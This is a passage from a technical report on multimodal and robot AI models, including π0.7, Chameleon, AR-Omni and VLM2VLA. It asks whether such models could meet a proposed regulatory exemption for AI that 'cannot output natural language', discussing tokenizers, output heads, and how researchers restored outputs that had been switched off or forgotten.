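The competitor comes from the π series of models by Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company. The first model, π0, attached a smaller network, called the action expert, to a vision-language model. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) notes that many other researchers have adopted the approach.

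Speed is one reason for the split. The largest RT-2 produced only one to three actions a second because all 55 billion weights were needed to produce every token of each action. The model in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) has about 5 billion weights, with roughly 4 billion in a language and vision network based on Gemma 3 and 860 million in the action expert. The expert produces 50 steps of movement at once, which is one second on most of the company's robots, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before it gets a new set.

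The expert outputs continuous values by a method called flow matching. It starts with random noise and shifts it, in a few steps, towards a sensible movement. *AdaVLA* (2026) sets out the usual recipe. In training, the developer mixes a recorded movement A with noise ε in varying proportions,

x(τ) = (1 − τ) · ε + τ · A,

where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all movement). The network sees the mixture and learns to estimate A − ε, the direction from noise to movement. Say the noise for one motor is −0.8 and the recorded command is 0.4. The direction is then 1.2. In use, π0.7 takes five steps, and with perfect estimates each would add 0.24, which takes the value from −0.8 to 0.4.

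While it does this, the expert uses the larger network's internal values for the camera images and the instruction. It never scores a list of tokens, and no number in its output corresponds to a word.

The larger network still handles language. Ai and colleagues train it to predict FAST tokens, and its training data also include plain text, questions about pictures and captions for videos. They keep the expert's training from changing the larger network, so that learning to move smoothly does not disrupt what that network has learned. At run time, π0.7 can also take a short written instruction, such as "open the fridge door", for each stage of a longer job. These instructions can come from a person or from a second model with the same architecture, which the team can make by fine-tuning π0.7 on recordings of a human coach.

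The term "action token" could mislead a drafter. Ai and colleagues use it for the expert's 50 positions, although these hold continuous values and are not drawn from a numbered list. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses the term much more broadly, counting eight kinds of action token, including descriptions in language and computer code. Under that usage, an exemption for models that "output only action tokens" could cover a model that writes programs.

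### What the robot models of 2026 use

The π series is fairly representative of mainstream robot models. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), the older π0.5 was still a common starting point more than a year after its release, and both top entries in the 2025 BEHAVIOR contest, a set of simulated household chores, used it. NEO-VLA, a small model from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and two partners, also joins a language and vision network to a flow-matching action module. It keeps nearly all of its scores on language and image tests if its developers mix language and image data into the robot training.

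Some systems combine the two designs. Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Meituan first trained its robot model on discrete action tokens, then moved to flow matching for continuous control. Others, such as PhysBrain 1.5, keep one vocabulary. It adds tokens for actions and for predicted views of the scene to the open model Qwen3-VL and produces them in the same next-token sequence, according to the same French news site's *DeepCybo PhysBrain 1.5 obtient un score de 72,5 sur 28 benchmarks* (2026).

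A language model can also control a robot with hardly any modification. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* describes an entry in the 2026 BEHAVIOR contest that gave 14 tasks to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, because the agent could solve some tasks that the team's trained robot model could not. SenseTime's SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B chooses whether to call a vision-language-action model or write code that moves the arm, according to DoNews' *商汤发布机器人视觉语言模型SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B正式版* (2026). A ban on text output would prevent that system from writing this code.

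The clearest departure is Praxis-1, from the video-generation company Runway. Runway's *Praxis-1* presents the model as a way to turn training on video into control of real robots. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that predicts video and actions together, neither of which is text.

### How far a separate module supports an exemption

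A defender of the exemption can argue that the action expert improves on RT-2. A few lines of software keep RT-2 from producing text during robot tasks, whereas an action expert has no output row for any word, so changing a setting can't make it write. If a manufacturer also left out the program that turns the larger network's values into scores for words, a robot with π0.7's design would have no working way to produce text. An inspector could confirm that from the files, without guessing whether some prompt might restore the robot's ability to write.

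This is a good argument about the expert, but the expert is only about 17 per cent of π0.7 and can't work without the larger network. The rest is a language and vision model that has continued to train on text. Gemma models use the same table to look up the words they read and to score the words they write. A robot like this that can read "open the fridge door" therefore still has the table, and a programmer could reconnect it for output with a little code. The network would probably produce readable sentences, because it was trained on them so recently.

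The separation can even protect the ability to write. In one test, NEO-VLA's developers froze the language and vision network and trained only the action module. The frozen network's weights did not change, so it can write exactly as well as it did before the robot training. According to DoNews, the robot still completed 90.9 per cent of the tasks in a standard simulation, against 95.3 per cent when the whole model was trained.

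A drafter would have to decide which part of the model the exemption covers. If it covers only the action expert, that part qualifies under the weights reading, but a halt on AI training is hardly aimed at networks as small as 860 million weights. If it covers the whole model, π0.7 and the frozen NEO-VLA do not qualify, because each contains a network that can write or needs only minor work to do so.

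Praxis-1 has a better claim to the category, because its developers started from video and it produces no text tokens. It might satisfy the weights reading if writing that appears inside a video doesn't count. The retraining reading is harder to judge, since inspecting a network of that kind doesn't show how quickly it could learn to write. Runway has released the weights and the code for further training, and allows commercial use, so anyone with enough chips can try to teach it.

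## Early-fusion and any-to-any models: what is shared and what stays separate

A fixed formula can turn a motor command into a token, but pictures and sounds hold too much detail for that, so models that produce them use neural networks as tokenizers. Developers can then send every token through the same weights or give pictures or speech their own weights. An inspector who wanted to stop a model from writing would need to know which design the developers chose, because only some designs have a separate part that writes.

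### How a picture or a sound becomes a row of tokens

An image tokenizer consists of an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. Its developers train it on ordinary pictures until the decoder can redraw a picture from its tokens. In *Dynin-Omni*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a typical ready-made tokenizer and kept it unchanged while they trained their main model.

The encoder shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and describes each cell with a list of values, z. As in the robot model, the tokenizer then picks the nearest codebook entry, e(k):

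token = the k for which ‖z − e(k)‖² is smallest.

Suppose the lists have only two values and the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.2) for a cell. Entry 17 in the codebook is (1.0, 0.0), entry 42 is (0.0, 1.0) and entry 88 is (0.5, 0.5). The squared distances are 0.05, 1.45 and 0.25, so the cell becomes token 17. The decoder later draws that cell from (1.0, 0.0).

Real codebooks are much larger. The one in *Emu3.5* (2025), a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has 131,072 entries of 256 values each. The encoder in DALL-E, OpenAI's early image generator, scored all 8,192 codes for each cell and chose the one with the highest score, instead of measuring distances (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, 2021).

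Cell size determines how many tokens a picture needs. In *Emu3* (2024), the predecessor of Emu3.5 used 8-by-8-pixel cells, so a 512-by-512-pixel picture took 4,096 tokens. Emu3.5 uses 16-by-16-pixel cells and needs a quarter as many.

Small text is among the first details to degrade when an image is converted to tokens. Ramesh and colleagues noticed that their tokenizer sometimes lost or distorted fur, thin lines and the writing on a shopfront. Emu3.5 has an optional second decoder that redraws the same tokens at twice the resolution, with clearer text and faces. Whether a word in a picture is legible can therefore depend on the decoder as well as on the model that generated the tokens.

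Models can tokenize sound in a similar way. *Unified-IO 2* (Lu, Clark and colleagues, 2023) turned about four seconds of audio into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment, and tokenized the chart like a picture, into 512 tokens. Dynin-Omni's speech tokenizer produces 25 tokens a second from a list of 4,096. These tokens record what the speaker says but not the speaker's voice. The decoder adds a voice from 24 preset styles, which combine two genders, four emotions and three pitches. Speech tokens like these resemble a phonetic script, so a drafter who counted only text tokens as language would miss them.

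### From DALL-E to Emu3

DALL-E was trained on captions and images joined into single sequences, with up to 256 text tokens from a vocabulary of 16,384 followed by 1,024 image tokens. OpenAI presented it as an image generator, but Ramesh and colleagues also trained it to predict the captions, giving text errors a weight of one eighth and image errors a weight of seven eighths. It therefore learned something about writing captions, but it got no practice at describing a picture, because the caption always came first. Under the weights reading, an inspector could not assume that even this image generator was unable to write.

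Unified-IO 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, added sound. Lu and colleagues trained its largest version, which has about 7 billion weights, from scratch on text, images, audio and video. The model writes robot actions as text commands, such as "move ahead", so removing its text tokens would also disable its robot control. Training became less stable as the developers added modalities. In one large run, the error rose sharply after 350,000 steps, and they had to change the architecture.

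Meta's Chameleon (2024) is the best-known example of early fusion, which means training one network from the start on sequences that mix modalities. It has one vocabulary for text and image tokens and turns each picture into 1,024 tokens. Every token passes through the same weights, and the model learns by next-token prediction throughout. *Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta kept training stable by lowering the learning rate and adding extra normalisation steps, which keep internal values within bounds. Meta released the model without image output.

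Sharing the weights required much more training data. *Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) notes that Chameleon needed 9.2 trillion training tokens, including image tokens, to match the text performance of Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion. The paper also examines a model of the same design with speech added. This model processed all tokens the same way, but its internal values for text, speech and images formed separate clusters in each of the four layers plotted.

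These clusters show that the network represents the modalities differently, but not that language can be cut out of it. The same weights compute all three clusters, so removing the weights behind one would damage the others.

Emu3 extended the method to video. Its developers then trained the pretrained model further to make two versions. They counted errors only on image tokens for the version that generates images, and ignored those errors for the version that answers questions about images. Both versions started from the same weights, already trained to write captions. The image-generation training gave the model no practice at writing, but it did not aim to remove that skill.

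### One vocabulary, from left to right

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AR-Omni*, apply Chameleon's approach to three modalities. Their model has 7 billion weights and a vocabulary that joins three lists:

V = V(text) ∪ V(speech) ∪ V(image).

It assigns a probability to a whole row of tokens x(1), …, x(T) by multiplying the probabilities of each token given those before it:

p(x) = p(x(1)) · p(x(2) | x(1)) · … · p(x(T) | x(1), …, x(T−1)).

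Special boundary tokens mark where a stretch of sound or a picture begins and ends.

Suppose a user asks aloud for a picture of a waterfall in a forest and wants a transcript of the request as well. If the recording lasts five seconds, it becomes 200 speech tokens, at AR-Omni's rate of 40 a second. A boundary token goes on either side of them, and another token marks the end of the request. The model then produces its answer in one row:

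1. It writes the transcript, one text token at a time.
2. After the last word, the token with the highest score is the one that opens a picture.
3. The model produces 1,024 image tokens, each of which depends on the request, the transcript and the part of the picture already in the row.
4. It closes the picture with another boundary token and ends the message.
5. The program around the model displays the text and passes the image tokens to a decoder with 41 million weights, which draws the waterfall.

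The model is likely to produce words after the request and image tokens after the opening marker because its training examples followed that order. Cheng and colleagues also trained it on plain picture requests, where the answer starts with the marker. An operator who always inserted the marker would therefore get a picture and no transcript. As with RT-2's restriction to action tokens, this would fit the category "cannot output natural language" only under the product reading.

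AR-Omni also shows roughly how much compute it takes to add an output. Cheng and colleagues started with Anole, a model that handled text and images but not speech. Their main training run took 140,000 steps, each on 480 sequences of at most 1,300 tokens, for a total of up to 87 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that is no more than 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP, a little over a third of the MIRI draft's threshold for requiring approval. The finished model made 6.5 errors per 100 words when reading text aloud.

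That result is relevant to the retraining reading, but it concerns speech, not text. Anole had already learned a great deal of language, and the speech recordings came with transcripts. A network that had never learned any language would have to learn much more before it could write.

### Filling in blanks

A model can write in an order other than left to right. *Omni-Diffusion* (2026) describes one that starts with a row of blanks and predicts them all at once. The program keeps the least uncertain predictions, leaves the other positions blank and reruns the model until the row is full. These blanks are usually called "mask tokens", but they are unrelated to output masks.

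In training, the developer hides some of the tokens in a real sequence and reduces the error

L = −Σ b(i) · log p(s(i) | the row with blanks),

where b(i) is 1 if position i is blank and 0 otherwise. The formula resembles Gato's masked loss, with one important difference. Gato's developers never counted errors on images, whereas here the blanks fall at random on tokens of every modality.

Omni-Diffusion builds on Dream-7B, a text model that works by filling in blanks. It adds 16,384 speech tokens and 8,192 image tokens to Dream-7B's vocabulary and enlarges the tables for reading and scoring tokens to match. The rest of the architecture is unchanged.

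To get a spoken answer, the program places the marker that opens speech a quarter of the way along the row of blanks. In a row of 400, the model fills the first 100 positions with text and the other 300 with the matching speech. It generates both parts at the same time, so the speech can follow the wording of the text. The operator sets the switch to speech before generation starts, whereas AR-Omni's own output can determine when it switches to another modality. The operator could presumably also leave no space for text.

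Dynin-Omni, from Seoul National University, uses the same principle with 8 billion weights. It fills in text and speech block by block and pictures all at once. If the model is unsure about a token, the program can blank it again and let the model reconsider. Kim and colleagues gave each modality its own stretch of the vocabulary, which, counting from zero, produces these ranges:

| Numbers | Modality | Tokens |
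|---|---|---|
| 0–126,079 | Text | 126,080 |
| 126,080–134,271 | Images and video frames | 8,192 |
| 134,272–138,367 | Speech | 4,096 |

At every blank, the model computes a probability for each of the 138,368 tokens. Kim and colleagues say that no layer is reserved for any modality, so the model can identify a token's modality only from the token's number.

Although the ranges are separate, the skills depend on shared weights. When Kim and colleagues taught the model speech and video, it got noticeably worse at text and images. They repaired much of the damage by taking a weighted average of the old weights (60 per cent) and the new ones (40 per cent). The averaged model kept up to 84 per cent of the original performance on the older tasks, and they then trained it further on all modalities. Learning speech could not have damaged text in this way if the two had used different weights.

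*Modaliff* (Kieu, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that also produces text, images and audio with a single network but keeps the modalities more separate. Each modality stays in its own kind of sequence, and labels attached to the tokens identify the modality. An inspector would have to look at the labels instead of a range of numbers.

### One network with two ways of producing output

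Transfusion avoids the loss of detail in tokenizing by keeping pictures as continuous values. The network predicts text one token at a time and produces pictures by diffusion, which removes random noise in steps, much like the flow matching in π0.7. Training adds the two kinds of error together:

L = L(text) + λ · L(image),

where λ sets how much the image errors count.

When the model outputs the token that marks the start of a picture, the program adds a block of noise to the sequence, runs the network repeatedly to remove the noise, and then returns to generating text. Text and pictures have separate input and output layers but share nearly all the weights in between. Zhou and colleagues trained a version with 7 billion weights that matched the first Llama model on text tests.

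In comparisons, Transfusion generated better images than Chameleon's method with less than a third of the computation. It matched Chameleon's method on text with 50 to 60 per cent of the FLOPs.

Text output is easier to remove in this design, because a developer could delete the whole text output layer without changing the layers that produce pictures. If the program then started each picture, the model would still generate images but could not score words. As with π0.7, though, the rest of the network would still have learned to write, so the model would meet the weights reading only if that reading applied to the last layer alone.

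### Separate weights for separate modalities

Liang and colleagues went further and gave each modality its own weights in every layer. The modalities meet only in attention, the operation by which one position in the row draws on others. For each token x(i), a layer computes a query, a key and a value:

q(i) = x(i) · W_Q[m(i)], k(i) = x(i) · W_K[m(i)], v(i) = x(i) · W_V[m(i)],

where m(i) is the token's modality and selects which weights W to use. The layer then compares each query with the keys of the other tokens it may look at, whatever their modality, and mixes their values accordingly. The design, Mixture-of-Transformers, matched a Chameleon-style model of 7 billion weights with 55.8 per cent of the FLOP.

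This model has a set of weights that handles only text. Deleting these weights would end the model's ability to write, but the model also uses them to read, because a prompt such as "a waterfall in a forest" consists of text tokens. Without them, the image weights would have no usable keys and values from the prompt. An image generator that takes written requests would stop working, though one that only continues or edits pictures might still work.

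BAGEL, an open model from 2025, divides its weights by task. *G²TR* (2026) describes one set for understanding and one for generating pictures, with 7 billion of the 14 billion weights active at a time. BAGEL's own paper, *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025), says the division reduces conflicts between tasks. BAGEL can also write out some reasoning before it generates a picture, which it could not do without text output.

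Ye, An and colleagues (2026) extended BAGEL to 15 modalities in *MODUS*. They describe their model as free of modality-specific components, although it has two "experts" with independent weights. One expert makes all the picture-like outputs, including photographs, depth maps and object outlines. The other writes text, but it also produces object coordinates and the numerical image descriptions that other vision networks use. Deleting the second expert would therefore remove several non-language outputs as well as text. Some picture outputs also include language, because MODUS puts an object's name, in text tokens, before each picture that marks where the object is.

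MODUS also shows how an output type can depend on training alone. In early experiments, the model sometimes drew a map of surface directions when instructed to draw a depth map. The same expert produces both kinds of map. Ye and colleagues found that the first few noise-removal steps usually determine which kind of picture appears, and that their training had covered those steps too little. Spreading the training evenly over all steps made the mistake much rarer. An inspector would have had to run the model to find the mistake, because the list of components could not have revealed it.

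### Speech modules and models that only write

Qwen2.5-Omni generates speech in a separate module. Its main network, the Thinker, takes in text, images, video and sound. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), a second network, the Talker, uses the Thinker's internal values to predict speech units. The Thinker could still write text if the Talker were removed, but the Talker can't generate speech without the Thinker.

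*Ovis-Embedding* reuses this architecture for search and leaves out speech generation. It turns each text, picture or recording into a list of numbers, with similar lists for items with similar content. Such a product returns no language, even though its weights come from a model that could write. It would therefore fit the category "cannot output natural language" under the product reading, but would fit under the weights reading only if too little of the original model's writing ability had survived.

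*Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, a Tencent model with 5 billion weights that takes in documents, images, audio and video but outputs only text. That text includes chemical structures, sheet music, tables and the positions of objects, all written in standard notations. The model also writes captions and transcripts, so it plainly fails the test for the exemption. It can perform ten different tasks on four kinds of input with a single output type, so the number of modalities is a poor measure of a model's breadth.

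### What counts as native output

The model in a chat product may generate a picture itself or call another model to do so. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote a description and sent it to DALL-E 3, a separate image generator. In 2024, OpenAI presented GPT-4o as one network that could take in and produce text, images and sound. The picture appears in the chat either way, so an inspector would need access to the parts, or the developer's account of how they connect, to tell which design a product uses.

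Researchers disagree about which outputs are native, even with open models. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), from the South Korean company Naver, presents a single model for text, images and audio. The model's main network chooses 729 image tokens, and a diffusion network with 2 billion weights turns them into a picture and fills in the missing detail. Kim and colleagues do not count this as native, because so much of the drawing happens outside the main network. They count an older model, AnyGPT, as native. Cheng and colleagues, however, criticise AnyGPT for relying on an external image decoder with about 900 million weights.

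For text output, the main network or one of its experts picks the words in all of these models, and the decoder only looks them up. A rule about image output would have to settle how large a decoder may be before it becomes a second model, but that question would rarely arise for ordinary text.

### Why the category might survive

The best evidence for the category is in the models' vocabularies. When developers add pictures or sound to a language model, they usually leave the text tokens' IDs unchanged and give the new tokens a separate range of IDs.

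| Model | Text tokens | Image tokens | Speech tokens | Text as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 16,384 | 8,192 | none | 67% |
| Emu3 | 151,854 | 32,768 | none | 82% |
| Emu3.5 | 151,854 | 131,072 | none | 54% |
| Dynin-Omni | 126,080 | 8,192 | 4,096 | 91% |

An inspector could find the range of token IDs used for text in the tokenizer's files and check whether the output head has rows for it. In Emu3.5, those rows hold about 780 million weights, or 2.3 per cent of the model's 34.1 billion. A rule could deny an exemption to any model whose output head has rows for text.

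This would be a much more reliable test than asking a chatbot to write and seeing whether it refuses. It would also work better on these models than on Gato, which uses the same numbers for button presses and fragments of text, or on RT-2, one version of which writes movements as ordinary numerals.

Still, the test depends on text tokens being used only for text. Unified-IO 2 also uses them to control robots. In Emu3's training data, ordinary text before each image's tokens gives the image's resolution, so a version without text output would need a program to supply that text. Developers could work around such problems, but they would have to redesign the model to meet the rule.

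A harder problem is that somebody can add the text rows again. Naver's developers built HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni by adding rows for image and audio tokens to a finished text model. At first they trained only the new rows, on 302 billion tokens, and kept the text rows and the layers of the network frozen. Somebody could use the same procedure to give text rows back to a model that had lost them. The number of tokens required would depend on how much information about language the remaining weights still contained, and a model like Emu3.5 would contain a lot.

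The range also shows only what the developer meant each token to stand for, so it can't rule out words in generated speech or images. The test is still useful because it can establish that the model, as delivered, has no direct way to output text.

### Models that write raw bytes

Some models have no text range because they predict the next byte of a file instead of the next token. Every file is a sequence of bytes, each with one of 256 values. Two research models from 2024 work this way. bGPT learns from the bytes of several kinds of file, including text, images and sound. JPEG-LM generates pictures as JPEG files, so it needs no learned codebook.

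The beginning of a typical JPEG file shows the difficulty. Its first ten bytes are

255, 216, 255, 224, 0, 16, 74, 70, 73, 70.

In ASCII, the last four bytes spell "JFIF", which names a version of the format. Later in the file, the value 74 is part of the compressed picture rather than the letter "J". An output mask that blocked the values of all letters would stop the model from writing English, but also from writing a valid picture. A byte model has this problem with every letter of the alphabet, as Gato did with 1,024 of its numbers.

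The format also allows text comments, which begin with the bytes 255 and 254 and can hold thousands of characters that an ordinary image viewer never displays. A file could therefore display as a normal photograph and also contain an essay. An operator could run a program that checks each file's structure and deletes the comments, but, like an output mask, this would leave the model's weights unchanged.

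Whether a byte model tends to write English depends on the statistics it has learned, as with Shannon's artificial sources. A model trained only on photographs and one trained on both photographs and text files could have identical architectures and vocabularies. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to see the training data or test what each model writes.

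## Experiments in switching off, losing and restoring an output modality

Two models with the same components can differ in whether they produce text, so listing a model's components doesn't show whether an output type depends on its weights or its settings. Removing an ability and trying to restore it is more informative. Researchers have done this with abilities that a developer had switched off, that later training had overwritten, or that the training data had never covered.

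### How Meta switched off Chameleon's pictures

Meta trained the early-fusion model Chameleon to produce both text and images. In 2024, it released to researchers only versions that accept both but return only text, and said that it was not releasing "the Chameleon image generation model". The public files still contained most of what is needed to generate images, although the phrase suggests a separate model.

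One obstacle to image output was a setting in Meta's code for running Chameleon. The code, as copied into an online demo and perhaps altered there, has one option for text and another for images. Each option adds tokens to a list, and an output mask blocks all tokens not on it. With images off, the list lacks the token that starts an image, so the model never begins one.

The same code can switch off text output. If the operator allows only images, the program immediately starts generating an image and permits only image tokens for 1,024 steps. A complete Chameleon run this way would fit "cannot output natural language" only under the product reading.

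Another obstacle was a missing image decoder, at least for people who used the popular software library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Meta had evidently included the decoder in its files, but the library's conversion script skipped it, with the comment "we dont do image generation yet". A proposed change to the library, published by Hugging Face, deletes the lines that skip the decoder.

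The only sign of a change to the weights is a plot of the output head in *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*, by Hu, Ma and colleagues. To the researchers, the rows for tokens 4 to 8,197, which cover the image codebook and the two markers around a picture, looked "as if noise has been added", but Meta's announcement does not mention noise. Meta's use policy is also a legal obstacle, since it forbids users from enabling functions that Meta has disabled.

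### Half an hour of training

In *ANOLE*, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) restored the model's image output within weeks. They trained only the rows of the output head that score image tokens, which hold fewer than 40 million of the model's 7 billion weights (under 0.6 per cent), and froze the rest. Training used 5,859 images and took about 30 minutes on eight A100 chips. At the chips' full rated speed, that is at most about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.05 per cent of the MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10^22.

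The resulting model, Anole, could draw a cup of coffee beside a croissant, or write a recipe with pictures between the steps. Chern and colleagues judged it only by looking at samples. According to the documentation in the proposed library change, Anole tends to produce blank patches. Hu and colleagues, who include several of Anole's developers, found that it often left out part of a request, such as the pedestrians in a city street. They trained the same rows on 30,000 images and then added another 100,000, which improved some details but did not make the model follow instructions much better.

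Improving the pictures meant changing the rest of the network, which was harder. When the team retrained all the weights with the original settings, the model drew only stripes. In a later attempt on a different set of images, the training error fell from 5 to 0.005, but the pictures became chaotic. After the team adjusted the method, a fully retrained 7-billion-weight model scored just over 0.39 on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and numbers of items. Hu and colleagues consider that score comparable to that of the Chameleon version Meta kept private.

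Their most revealing experiment trained the output head on just four pictures, all of human faces. Afterwards, the model could also draw camels, dogs, wine glasses and valleys. Four faces can't teach a network what a camel looks like, so the frozen layers must already have held that information, and the training had only reconnected it to the output.

This also shows that fine-tuning revealed Chameleon's ability to generate images rather than creating it, because the ability was still in the weights, apart from the last layer. A second project, Align-Anything, supports this. Its *Chameleon Plus Fine-Tuning Pipeline* describes how the developers restored image output to the same model with about 4,600 images.

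### From missing pictures to missing words

Anole's developers restored image output, and the model's text rows were intact throughout. Applying this result to a model without text output assumes that text rows could be restored as easily.

The model's structure gives good reason to expect this, because the output head scores text and image tokens in the same way. If the layers below still compute what should come next in a sentence, training only has to fit new rows in the head that map the network's last internal values to words.

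The number of training examples per row would differ between images and text, though. Anole's 5,859 images contain about 6 million tokens. If these were spread evenly over the 8,192 codebook entries, each row would get about 730 examples in one pass through the data. Text is much less even, because a few common fragments make up most of any page, and 6 million tokens of English might not include some rare fragments at all. Common words would therefore probably return first, and a full vocabulary would take more text. A model restricted to common words could still write readable English, so the delay would do little to support an exemption.

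Chameleon's frozen layers also kept everything they had learned about pictures. To remove language more thoroughly, a developer would have to change those layers. Robot developers often remove language this way by accident.

### Language lost in robot training

A network trained on a new task can lose its ability to do an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This can affect any modality. Hu and colleagues trained all of Anole's weights on text alone, and the model lost its ability to generate images. When they trained it on a mix of ordinary text and requests for images, Anole could still write, generate images and describe images, but it could no longer alternate text and images in one answer.

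Language is usually the output that degrades in robot models. *Actions as Language* compares several of these models on questions about pictures. TextVQA questions are about writing in photographs and require short answers, while MMStar and most of MMMU are multiple choice.

| Model | Robot training | TextVQA | MMStar | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | None | 42.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 |
| OpenVLA, built on Prismatic | Robot data only | 0 | 0 | 26.3 |
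| Gemma 3 (12 billion weights) | None | 68.9 | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| VLM2VLA, built on Gemma 3 | Small add-on, movements in words | 64.9 | 48.0 | 42.7 |
| VLM2VLA-AT, built on Gemma 3 | Small add-on, digits replaced by unused tokens | 64.2 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| MolmoAct | Robot and other data mixed | 57.5 | 1.2 | 28.4 |
| π0.5 | Robot and other data mixed | 10.0 | 21.7 | 24.0 |

OpenVLA scored zero on ten of the paper's twelve tests, although 31,744 of its 32,000 tokens still represent text. Someone who checked only for text tokens would therefore classify it as a model that can write, even though its responses to questions might suggest that it can't.

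A score of zero doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge being tested. A model trained to output only movements may answer a question with movement tokens, which score zero regardless of what its deeper layers have computed. OpenVLA also scored 43.0 on the Chinese version of a test on which it scored zero in English, though this might be a quirk of the scoring.

In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tested the writing of π0.5 and π0-FAST, two robot models built on Google's PaliGemma, which has about 3 billion weights. They scored captions with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a human reference in the same order. PaliGemma scored 33.6, π0.5 9.4 and π0-FAST 1.2.

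Some of the robot models' captions repeated a single word, such as "Wood Wood Wood". Others were fragments like "Colored" or strings of stray symbols. π0.5 still produced some words that fitted the scene, including "Robot" and "Kitchen pan", so it had kept part of the connection between pictures and vocabulary despite losing grammar. A drafter would have to decide whether a model that can label a pan but can't form a sentence outputs natural language.

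### Ways to prevent the loss

VLM2VLA kept more than 85 per cent of Gemma 3's performance on the tests in *Actions as Language*. Its developers expressed the robot's movements in words and numerals, and trained the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + B · A,

where B and A are two thin tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With B only 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the two together hold about 131,000, or 0.8 per cent as many.

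The developers had argued that forgetting comes from a mismatch between robot data and the text in the original training. If so, VLM2VLA-AT should have forgotten much more than VLM2VLA, because it replaces the digits with tokens that Gemma 3 hardly uses. But it kept its language ability about as well, and the paper concludes that LoRA was mainly responsible for preserving it. Replacing the digits did affect control. When told to pick up the item above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60 per cent of trials and VLM2VLA-AT in 30 per cent.

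LoRA does not alter W, which is important for an exemption. If a developer stores the correction separately, anyone can leave it out and recover the original language model without any training. Adding B · A to W permanently makes this harder, but the test scores show that the combined model can still answer questions.

Another method, co-training, mixes robot data with captions, questions and other material from outside robotics. Its results vary widely. MolmoAct did well at reading text in photographs but badly on MMStar, and π0.5 did poorly on most tests. Co-training preserved nearly all of NEO-VLA's scores, and Brohan and colleagues credited it with reducing forgetting in RT-2. *Actions as Language* points out that developers have to find a suitable mixture by trial and error, and each trial requires training a model with billions of weights.

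Knowledge insulation protects language in models with a separate action module, such as π0.7, by blocking the error signal from the module's mistakes before it reaches the language network. Some developers go further and freeze that network completely. Aissi and colleagues object that a frozen network can't fully adapt to robot control, which fits the small drop in task success that NEO-VLA's developers saw.

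All these methods exist because robot developers want their models to keep their language ability. VLM2VLA could follow instructions in Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi, although its robot training had included none of them. OpenVLA did better on the simplest tasks, such as picking up a carrot, probably because it was trained on far more robot data. An exemption that required a model to forget language would reward developers for giving up a useful skill, and they would want to be able to recover it.

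### Recovering language from the parent model

Aissi and colleagues recovered most of it for π0.5, with help from PaliGemma. For each table of weights, they subtracted the parent's values from the robot model's. They then split the difference into separate patterns of change, ordered by size, and let an algorithm decide how much of each pattern to keep:

W(merged) = W(parent) + Σ α(k) · σ(k) · u(k) · v(k)ᵀ.

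Here u(k) and v(k) describe the k-th pattern, σ(k) is its size, and α(k) is the share to keep, from 0 to 1. Setting every α to 0 gives PaliGemma, and setting every α to 1 gives the robot model. The algorithm adjusted only these shares, about 380,000 numbers. It used 5,000 captions from PaliGemma and 5,000 example movements from the robot model, and took about three hours on one H100 chip.

| Model | Captions (ROUGE-L) | Questions about pictures (VQAv2) | Simulated robot tasks completed |
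|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 33.6 | 53.8 | 0% |
| π0.5 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 91% |
| π0.5, merged | 29.5 | 48.7 | 90% |
| π0-FAST | 1.2 | 9.9 | 80% |
| π0-FAST, merged | 18.6 | 28.9 | 71% |

The merged π0.5 wrote grammatical captions and performed robot tasks almost as well as before. π0-FAST recovered less. Aissi and colleagues think this is because π0-FAST produces words and movements through the same output head, whereas π0.5 uses flow matching for movements. If they are right, a shared vocabulary makes lost language somewhat harder to restore without harming control.

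Simpler blends did not preserve both language and robot control. An equal mixture of PaliGemma and π0-FAST scored 21.7 on VQAv2 and completed no robot tasks. Choosing one mixing proportion for each layer of π0.5 restored much of the language ability, but the model could then complete only about 4 per cent of the robot tasks. The successful version of π0.5 was made by discarding the 200 largest patterns of change and keeping much of the smaller ones. This suggests that the damage to language came mostly from a few large changes, while control depended on many small ones.

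The merged π0.5's weights were also very close to the robot model's. Compared layer by layer, their cosine similarity was about 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A model that writes sentences and one that repeats "Wood" can therefore have nearly the same weights, so an inspector couldn't tell them apart by measuring how far a model's weights had moved from a known original.

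The method puts the parent's weights back, so it does not show that a robot model can relearn language in three hours. It works only if the parent is available and has the same structure. Someone who has PaliGemma already has a model that writes, but merging combines that ability with the skills from the robot training. This matters if the exempt training was the expensive part.

To measure relearning, a researcher would have to train π0.5 on text without using PaliGemma and compare how fast it learns with a new network of the same size. If π0.5 learned much faster, much of its language ability would have survived the robot training. Without such a comparison, its poor captions only weakly support the weights reading and are barely relevant to the retraining reading.

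### Knowledge that was never in the data

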